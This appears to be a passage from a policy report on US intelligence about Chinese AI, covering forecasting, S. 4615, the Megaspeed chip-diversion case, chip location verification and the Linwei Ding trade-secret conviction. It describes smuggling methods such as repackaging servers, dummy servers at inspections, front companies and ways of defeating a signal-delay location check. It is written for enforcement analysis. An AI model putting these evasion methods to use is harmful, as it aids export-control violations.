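The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose that on 1 December 2024 one analyst gave a 60 per cent chance that a Chinese company would release an open-weight reasoning model close to o1 within three months, and a colleague gave 10 per cent. R1 came out in January, so the first analyst scores 0.16 and the second 0.81. An analyst who gives every event a 50 per cent chance always scores 0.25.

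A single result proves little, and the scores depend heavily on how the question is worded. Had the question been whether the Chinese model would beat o1 on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, the answer would have been no, because R1 lost six of the eleven. The first analyst would then have scored 0.36 and the sceptical one 0.01. Forecasters would have to fix the test and the threshold in advance, and collect dozens of results before deciding whom to trust. S. 4615 would write the intelligence community's existing analytic standards into law. These standards already call for analysts to state how likely their judgements are, and the next step would be to score those estimates.

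Last, officials should have to act on the unit's findings or explain why they won't. No official had to respond to what specialists wrote about DeepSeek before R1 was released. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, American law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Congress could require the same of BIS or the National Security Council, with a shorter deadline, whenever the unit issued a formal warning.

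The centre would be cheap by the standards of intelligence. For illustration, a unit of 60 people at an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $18 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for national intelligence in 2027. Even at ten times that cost, it would take only about 0.2 per cent of the budget.

### The AI Action Plan, staff cuts and S. 4615

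The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also directed them to help the Pentagon regularly compare how far the American, rival and adversary security establishments had adopted AI. The plan directed the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls, and called for agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers.

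CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are the most visible part of this work. The rest is harder to judge from outside because the agencies' priorities and reports are classified. The first task also had five named partners but no leader, so it is again unclear who should have to explain the next surprise.

Meanwhile the intelligence agencies have been shrinking. Press reports in May 2025 said the administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA posts over several years, partly by hiring less, and thousands more elsewhere in the intelligence community. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that her office would lose more than 40 per cent of its staff. It is not clear from these figures how many of the people leaving tracked Chinese technology. But the cuts leave the Director's office with less capacity for the unit that Hannas proposed there as a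 fallback.

The overall budget request has not grown either. The request for 2026 was also $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Since prices have risen, the same sum buys a little less in 2027.

Section 303 of S. 4615 would also end the intelligence community's Foreign Languages Program within 90 days of becoming law, repealing its authority to promote critical languages and form partnerships with schools and universities. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill lists the change without giving a reason. Agencies would keep their own linguists and training courses, so the number of staff who read Chinese would not fall immediately. Any damage would come later, if fewer recruits arrived already able to read Chinese.

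The same section would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, whose job is to help agencies adopt commercial technology. Its loss matters less for this topic because the unit was not set up to study foreign AI, though an AI team would have benefited from help in buying software quickly.

In the other direction, section 605 would create a fellowship, named after the former senator Ben Sasse, that sends intelligence employees to work at technology companies. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, each of five agencies could choose two fellows a year, and fellows would afterwards have to serve for twice the length of the fellowship or repay its cost. The maximum of ten fellows a year would be a useful number for a small unit if they all worked at frontier AI companies, but they would return to five different agencies and nothing in the scheme would bring them together.

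Section 604, a less noticed provision, would stop the Director from using the office's management account to support analytic collaboration with non-profit organisations that take money from foreign governments. It would exempt money from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A research institute with a Japanese or German government grant could not take part, even if it employed engineers who read Chinese well. This would complicate the kind of partnership that Usher and colleagues wanted.

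### Open or secret sources

The DeepSeek and Huawei cases are a better guide to the value of open sources than the figure advocates often cite, that 85 per cent of scientific and technical intelligence comes from them. Published papers were enough to judge R1, while the chip counts depended on teardowns, trade data and people who talked. Hannas and Chang repeat the 85 per cent figure as one that both Americans and Chinese use, but they don't derive it, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Even if open sources supply 85 per cent of the documents, they may supply much less of the information a decision depends on.

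China has also been restricting access to open sources. In April 2023 CNKI, its main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a financial data company, limited foreign clients' access to Chinese company records. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not state secrets, so collecting them inside China has become riskier.

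According to press reports at the time, Chinese officials tightened access to such data partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used it to study China's army. Open-source analysts do not endanger agents when they publish, as spies might, but they can lose their sources, because the people they study can read the footnotes and restrict access. The centre would therefore have to choose between publishing its evidence, which lets others check it, and protecting its access.

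The closure is far from complete, because an army that buys from thousands of suppliers has to advertise somewhere. CSET's *Letter from the Director* describes a September 2025 study that used thousands of Chinese military procurement documents to show which companies were selling AI to the army, and a 2026 follow-up on what the army wanted to buy. The researchers worked from their own collection, which is another reason to save copies early.

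The greater uncertainty is whether China's strongest models will stay open. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for monitoring and early warning to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China. If Beijing decides that the strongest models are too dangerous or too valuable to release, foreign testers will lose access to the weights and probably to much of the technical detail published with them. Agencies would then have to replace their best public source with secret collection, and because recruiting agents is slow, they would have to start before they knew whether they needed them. This is the best reason to doubt a centre that relies on public material alone, but it does not justify ignoring that material while it is available.

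### The best model or the spread of AI

Even with good sources, a unit that watches only the best Chinese AI models could overestimate China's technological strength. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends less on who invents a technology than on who spreads it through the whole economy. In a 2023 paper on what he calls China's diffusion deficit, he used an international innovation index in which China ranked about 14th on average for measures of innovation but about 47th for measures of diffusion, such as businesses' use of computing. He cites the Soviet Union as a warning, because its research spending and large number of engineers impressed Western observers while its factories adopted new technology slowly.

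Chan, the Brookings researcher, also thinks the race for the best model is too narrow a measure, but he is more impressed by China. He told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if all that counted were compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at almost every mental task). Beijing has other goals. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that the Chinese government uses "general AI" to refer to aims such as higher manufacturing productivity, with models adapted to particular industries.

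The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a think tank that studies China, disputes that Beijing cares only about applications. It notes that Chinese directives have stressed original innovation since 2018 and that local governments began AGI projects in 2020. In its view, deployment earns money and political support, frontier research frees China from dependence on foreign technology, and each helps the other. Hannas and his colleagues take a similar view but expect the frontier to look different. A December 2025 study listed in CSET's *Peer Watch* describes China as supporting "embodied AI" (AI in robots and drones) both as a business and as a possible route to AGI.

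Whether frontier capability or adoption matters more depends on the danger. A model that can break into networks is a threat as soon as it is released, even if Chinese industry never adopts it, so a team concerned with hacking has to follow the frontier closely. Ding's question about adoption matters more for economic and military strength over ten years. Hannas and Chang partly agree, since they also warned that China could win without the best algorithms. The Action Plan's comparison of how security establishments adopt AI covers only a small part of Ding's question, because most adoption happens in companies.

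Measuring diffusion also requires different methods from measuring model performance. A benchmark gives a score within a week, but there is no standard test for whether a steelworks in Hebei has changed how it schedules its furnaces. China's 70 per cent target is little help, because officials can count almost any device with a chatbot as an intelligent one. Analysts would have to estimate diffusion from cloud revenues, industrial surveys, software sales and visits. The unit would need economists and people who know Chinese industry to do this, but most of the proposals include little about hiring them.

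## The Megaspeed investigation and the tracing of diverted chips

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, started in 2023 and soon became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department alleged that a Chinese chief executive had worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia servers to China. Public records had made the company look suspicious well before then. Company registers showed its Chinese origins and customs data showed how much it imported, but neither could show where the servers ended up.

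### From a gaming company to an indictment

Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. In 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year. By then, Thairath Online reported, 7Road had sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company that Megaspeed's founder controlled. Megaspeed's head at the time was Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

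That sale matters legally because, under American rules in force since late 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for use elsewhere. A Singaporean company with no such parent could usually buy them without a licence. The legality of Megaspeed's purchases therefore depends partly on who really owned it, and C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

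The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The two departments have not said what the agents found. The Justice Department then took the lead, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

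*Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) noted that the New York Times made the investigation public in October 2025, relying on more than six unnamed officials and other people familiar with the companies. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating too. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the police had found no offence, but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to Singapore, and that investigations were continuing.

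In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and broker Ting-Wei Sun. The December indictment added Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. The department also says that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

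Washington blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of the restrictions. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to delay blacklisting because it warns suspects, but the inspection and Nvidia's refusal to sell had already warned the suspects in this case.

### Alleged, denied and proved

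The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports most of the replies to the charges.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Answer or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China | Prosecutors | Megaspeed says its business is lawful; prosecutors have not charged it |
| Liaw, Chang and Shao conspired to smuggle servers | Prosecutors | Liaw has pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
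| Sun took part in the scheme | Prosecutors | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence | US officials | China denies it; the indictment neither names nor accuses her |
| Nvidia's safeguards against diversion are too weak | Members of Congress | Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no diversion by Megaspeed but promised to look further |

Sun's plea is the only resolved part of the criminal case. It is good evidence that a smuggling scheme existed but weak evidence about Megaspeed, because Sun entered it about two months before prosecutors publicly tied the company to the scheme.

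The controversy over Nvidia has grown partly because of reports in November of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law, according to Gulf News' *US indictment alleges Megaspeed executive diverted Nvidia AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations. Nvidia often sells to server makers and may never deal with the machines' final users, so its earlier failure to find diversion does not contradict the indictment.

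Super Micro, which also faces no charges, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. But prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and they quote a message from that July in which Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly. If all these accounts are true, blocking Megaspeed by name did little, because the same people could order through other companies.

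### Following a server

Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A company such as Super Micro then builds them into servers, often with eight chips each, and sells the servers to a reseller or a cloud company, which installs them in a data centre.

eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the route that prosecutors set out in March. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls Company-1. A logistics firm removed the original packaging, put the servers into unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

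In the simplest deception, a buyer names itself as the end user when it places the order, although it is buying for somebody else. A reseller can also tell the truth at first and find a Chinese customer after delivery, when the server maker has little control left. A data centre can install the servers, pass an inspection and ship them out a month later. A cloud company can also keep the servers where they are and conceal who is renting them.

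Nvidia's invoices are a poor guide to where its chips end up. Its sales billed to Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, but shipments to customers there made up only about 2 per cent of its revenue in the second year, according to Fortune. Nvidia's total revenue that year was about $130 billion, so roughly $21 billion of the hardware it billed in Singapore went elsewhere. Much of that was ordinary business, because large companies often pay for equipment through one regional office.

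A government that finds a false statement may still be unable to trace the hardware once it crosses another border. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. Its law minister, K. Shanmugam, said officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and he had asked the Malaysian and American authorities for help (Fortune).

### Checks on paper

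BIS learns from licence records who wants to buy a controlled chip and what the buyer says it is for. It can use them to spot an applicant that has a blacklisted director or asks for far more chips than its business could use. The records don't cover sales that need no licence, and a company like Megaspeed could buy so many chips through such sales.

Customs data show the scale better. Malaysian and Indonesian records, which Thairath Online cites, put Megaspeed's imports up to November 2025 at about 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion. That averages about $34,000 a chip, a normal price for this class of hardware. The figures also allow a check against electricity supply. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling:

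136,000 × 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 204 megawatts

Investigators can compare this with the power supply of the sites where Megaspeed said it had installed the chips. If the sites had only 100 megawatts, about half the chips must have been in storage, switched off or somewhere else, though the comparison would not show which.

Customs records are much worse at catching smuggled goods, because smugglers write the descriptions of their own shipments. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of a single server. C4ADS warned that its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. A large shipment described as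 "computer parts" would not appear in its count.

American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury. The Treasury and BIS have together told them which signs of export evasion to look for, such as very large orders from new companies. Prosecutors say that Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, and a bank that saw those payments might have found them suspicious. But customers of legitimate cloud companies also pay large sums in advance, and a payment between banks in Singapore and Hong Kong in a currency other than the dollar may never pass through an American bank.

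Chinese records occasionally show who received the chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on purchases by universities that Washington had blacklisted. Such records are good evidence that chips reached a prohibited user, but a university has no reason to record which foreign company first lied about them.

### Inspections, serial numbers and informants

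In what BIS calls an end-use check, an inspector can see whether a warehouse or data centre exists and whether its owner can explain what it does. The visit needs the host government's consent, and the owner usually knows about it in advance. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the defendants prepared by setting up dummy servers after the real ones had left for China.

Inspectors can use serial numbers to check for dummy servers, since Nvidia and the server maker can record which machine went to which buyer. Anyone can move a label from a real server to a dummy, so to be sure, an inspector has to switch the machine on and read the number stored in the chip, which takes longer and needs some training. A serial number is most useful after police seize a server or a repair shop asks for help with one, because it identifies the first buyer, though not the resellers in between.

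People inside the companies often know about diversion first. According to the indictment, members of Super Micro's compliance team raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and Liaw pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed in 2025, would give people who report such cases to BIS a share of any fine. Their reports could provide evidence of intent, which customs data almost never do. The rewards would also attract false and malicious tips, and BIS would need people to sort them.

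Ordinary customer checks seem to have worked in one case. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three other men with trying to send chips to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. The Liaw case is a harder test of such checks because the alleged conspirators included a co-founder of the company doing the checking.

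### Locating a chip by signal delay

A newer idea is to have the chip help show where it is. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS proposed doing this by measuring how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

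greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and no software can make the signal travel faster. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore would not help the smuggler, because the chip itself has to sign the reply.

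A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be in China or may be in Johor on a congested network. The method is also too imprecise near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so even a 3-millisecond reply to a server there would leave some Chinese territory within range. Adding trusted servers in different cities would narrow the area.

A smuggler could most easily evade the check by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Regulators would then have to treat a missing reply as suspicious, although some honest owners keep their machines offline for security. BIS would still learn from a missing reply where to send an inspector, which is more than it usually knows now. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could reply from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

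Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location verification for advanced chips. That October, Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The indictment that supported this accusation came more than a year later.

### Nvidia's objections

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or built-in backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit them. This is a strong objection to any feature that can disable a chip remotely. It applies less well to a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number, without revealing its owner's data or obeying any command. Still, the check adds code that someone could attack, and governments with the power to require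 it might later ask for more.

Nvidia also worries about losing sales, because foreign buyers who distrust American chips might choose Huawei's instead. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Advocates of tracking reply that Huawei can't yet make enough chips to supply these buyers, and that a design open to outside inspection would remove much of the distrust. Neither side has much evidence about how many buyers would switch.

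Nvidia has also argued that smuggled chips are a bad investment because it does not service or support them. Reuters found in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, so the lack of official support seems to be more of an inconvenience than a barrier.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location partly from signal delay. This shows that such a check is feasible, and it could help an honest cloud company prove that its machines have not moved. Smugglers will not install the software, so it would catch diversion only if Nvidia or the government required it as a condition of sale.

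### Renting instead of smuggling

None of these location checks would reveal a Chinese company renting chips abroad, because the chips are where they should be. Renting out a restricted chip in a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese company was legal until recently, unlike smuggling one into China, and Megaspeed appears to have built much of its business on such rentals.

Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that record about $13.3 billion in deals, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The most prominent customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, put Apex's deposits at $3.6 billion. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian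 summary of the Reuters report, lists them as $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440.

Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. If the systems were such racks, Apex's deposits applied to roughly 76,000 chips and covered most of their purchase price. Apex would then have been financing the hardware as well as renting it, which makes it harder to say whose chips they were.

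The $13.3 billion total is a poor measure of how much hardware Megaspeed had. It combines purchases with deposits and loans, and about $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so the same chips may appear more than once. The records also do not show who ultimately used the computing power, whether Chinese companies had remote access, or whether any of the machines entered China. The US government blacklisted Apex along with Megaspeed in November. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never broke US export rules.

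Nvidia sees renting as a way to keep the world's AI companies dependent on American technology. Renting also helps Washington, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer if the rules change, whereas a smuggled chip is beyond US control. Some security officials and politicians object that the customer keeps whatever it has trained. A Chinese developer can rent chips for three months and download the finished model in hours, and the model is as capable as one trained on smuggled chips.

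Detecting this requires other records, such as the cloud company's customer accounts, payments and network traffic. Because a front company can sign a rental contract as easily as a purchase order, cloud companies would have to find out who owns their customers, much as banks do. BIS would need the right to see what they find.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the published figures measure different things.

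| Source | Period | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, about $13.4 million | Trade records that name restricted chips |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | Contracts, company filings and people in the trade |
| Prosecutors in the Liaw case | 2024–2025 | More than $2.5 billion in servers | Evidence from one alleged scheme |
| CNAS | 2024 | From 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000 | Press reports and other evidence, combined into a range |

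At Megaspeed's average price of $34,000, the chips in CNAS's middle estimate would be worth about $4.8 billion, and those in its low estimate $340 million. The prosecutors' figure of $2.5 billion, for one scheme over two years, makes the low estimate look unlikely. But eWeek describes the $2.5 billion as what Company-1 bought, and prosecutors gave a specific figure for diversion, $510 million, only for three weeks of 2025. If the case goes to trial, they may have to show how much of the rest reached China.

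Adding Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports to the total would also be wrong, because some of those chips may have gone to China while others may be running legally in Malaysia for Alibaba. Smuggling probably amounts to billions of dollars a year, but the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

### BIS and the two sections of S. 4615

BIS has few people for this work. It had fewer than 600 staff in 2025 and about a dozen export control officers abroad, who check civilian goods of every kind. CNAS found that one of these officers covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An officer who spent every working day inspecting data centres could visit perhaps 200 a year, and would have no time to check other goods, such as machine tools or aircraft parts. Congress gave the bureau about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Megaspeed's recorded imports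 were worth almost 20 times the 2026 budget.

The administration points to its record of charging 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026. Those cases show that prosecutors can act on good evidence. But in the Megaspeed case, about two years passed from the start of the investigation to the first indictment that named the company's alleged role, and hardware of this kind provides much of its value in its first two years.

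Section 606 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill, would create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. The department holds licence applications, companies' trade secrets and the names of informants, which a foreign intelligence service would want. An office with cleared staff and direct contact with the intelligence agencies could protect this information. It could also pass the agencies' warnings about buyers that may be fronts to BIS. It might, for example, pass on US officials' suspicions about Alice Huang. The office would not give BIS more inspectors, though, and a vague warning about an executive is hard to use in a licensing decision or in court.

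Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks before the government grants an AI export licence, including the risk that the technology spreads to others. At present an official can approve a sale because the named buyer looks honest, and no one has to ask where the technology might go next. An assessment would be most useful for a few very large sales, where analysts have time to study the buyer's owners, customers and power supply.

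If section 709 had been law in 2024, it would probably not have led to an assessment of Megaspeed, because the duty to assess begins with a licence and a company that passed as Singaporean could usually buy without one. To catch similar buyers, Congress would have to require licences for large sales to Southeast Asia, or order an assessment whenever one buyer's imports passed a set amount. Customs data would have been enough to trigger such an assessment of Megaspeed long before the indictment.

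## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI secrets

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding had copied Google's AI secrets into the notes application on his work laptop and uploaded them to a personal account. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the FBI called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. Google's systems logged Ding's activity throughout, but the company did not discover the main theft until about 19 months after it began.

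### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres, so he had permission to read most of what he later took. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories, which cover Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), the machines it builds around other companies' graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) lists specifications for the sixth version of the TPU, which Google did not announce until May 2024, a year after Ding's main uploads ended. Neither indictment mentions model weights.

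Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022, nearly 600 by July, and the last of the series on 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors accused Ding of taking more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. By the end of the case, they put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They called 105 of those documents trade secrets. Ding's lawyers said some of the rest hardly deserved protection. They told the jury that one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

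### The two start-ups

Ding began writing to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, according to The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial record. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips, and another worried that he knew only Google's way of doing things. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data security start-up. He made his first uploads the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800).

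That August the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. This is only partly true in law, though many engineers believe it. A trade secret can still be protected when someone has memorized it.

Ding spent almost five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and helped Rongshu look for investors while he still worked at Google. He left Rongshu that April and set up his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for linking large numbers of AI chips. He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains start-up founders. Prosecutors said he invented an e-mail address for a Google vice-president he had never met and used it to give himself a reference.

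On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he circulated a document saying that the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He had also discussed a 10 million yuan investment with a state-owned group in Shanghai, and in December he applied to a government talent programme there.

### How Google found out

The first upload Google noticed was much smaller. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account, and some of them contained information about Google employees. The company thought he might be changing jobs and planning to take colleagues with him. On 8 December, an investigator, Bradley Fuller, video-called Ding in China, where it was one in the morning. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and wasn't leaving. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller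 closed the case.

Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, someone outside Google, whose identity isn't public, told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off his access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. It collected his laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents broke down his door on 6 January, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

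| Fact | Who established it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of 66 files in December 2023 | Google | Monitoring of uploads |
| The main uploads of 2022–23 | Google, then the FBI | Activity logs, then a search of Ding's account |
| A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China | Google | Camera footage and an interview |
| Ding's presentation in Beijing | An unknown outsider | A tip to Google |
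| The flight booked for 7 January | FBI | Not disclosed |
| The job at Rongshu and the approaches to state bodies | Prosecutors | E-mails, WeChat messages and company documents |

Google therefore supplied most of the evidence of copying, and the government most of the evidence of motive. Google was also the victim, and the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers disputed that Google had done so, saying that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

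### Logs, travel and outside work

Google's logs were much more useful for reconstructing the theft than for warning of it. Its upload filter looked for identifying details such as a document's author or original folder. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed these details. Google's software also records about six million uploads and downloads a day, or about 2.1 billion over the 346 days of the main series. If each of Ding's documents counted once, they were about one event in 1.7 million.

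In May 2022, Ding uploaded 129 PDFs from his work laptop to a personal account in one day. That is a lot, whatever the files contain, and a rule that counted files might have caught him then. Google instead caught an upload half that size because of its contents.

The most avoidable mistake came on 8 December, when Fuller had a reason for suspicion and a complete record to check it against, but closed the case without searching that record. Google searched it three weeks later and quickly found the uploads. The delay mattered because, according to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after Fuller had closed the case.

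Ding's travel should have given Google another warning. The Department of Justice describes a Google alarm for "impossible" locations, which compares where an employee's badge opens a door with where their account connects to the network. Ding had left his badge with his intern, who scanned it in California on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding's laptop was in China. Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned colleagues' badges after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If so, many of the mismatches the alarm detected may have been harmless.

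Google relied on employees to disclose outside work. Ding's contract barred him from competing businesses, and he never mentioned either company. The day after his presentation, MiraclePlus published a profile of him that included his Google career. Anyone who followed Chinese start-up news could have read it a month before Google found out. Open-source analysts of the kind Hannas wants to hire might well have found it, but the main copying had ended half a year earlier.

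That order of events is hard to avoid. In May 2022 Ding was taking notes on documents his job allowed him to read, as he had done since his first day. Most of the evidence that set him apart from a diligent colleague came later, or was in private messages that Google had no right to read. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". Better monitoring would have helped. Letting fewer people open the documents would also have helped, and it requires no judgement about anyone's intentions, but it slows engineering because people learn from systems they don't work on.

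### The arithmetic of screening

Companies can't simply make their alarms more sensitive, because thieves are so rare. Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has 20,000 staff, of whom 5 are thieves. Its screening tool catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

thieves flagged = 5 × 80% = 4

innocent people flagged = 19,995 × 1% ≈ 200

Only about 2 per cent of the people flagged are thieves, even though the tool classifies 99 per cent of the staff correctly. If the company runs it every month and its mistakes are random each time, it will flag about 11 per cent of innocent staff at least once a year.

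Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a person is flagged. If an investigator spends two hours reading each flagged person's logs, the 204 cases take about ten working weeks, which a large company can easily spare, and the employees never need to know. But if a flag leads to a suspension or a visit from the FBI, the tool harms 50 innocent people for every thief it catches.

National origin is a far worse screen. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 were born in China and they include 3 of the 5 thieves, a much higher rate than among their colleagues. Flagging all 4,000 would miss two thieves and sweep in 3,997 innocent people. About one in every 1,333 people flagged would be a thief, compared with one in 51 for the tool.

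### Why the espionage verdict fell

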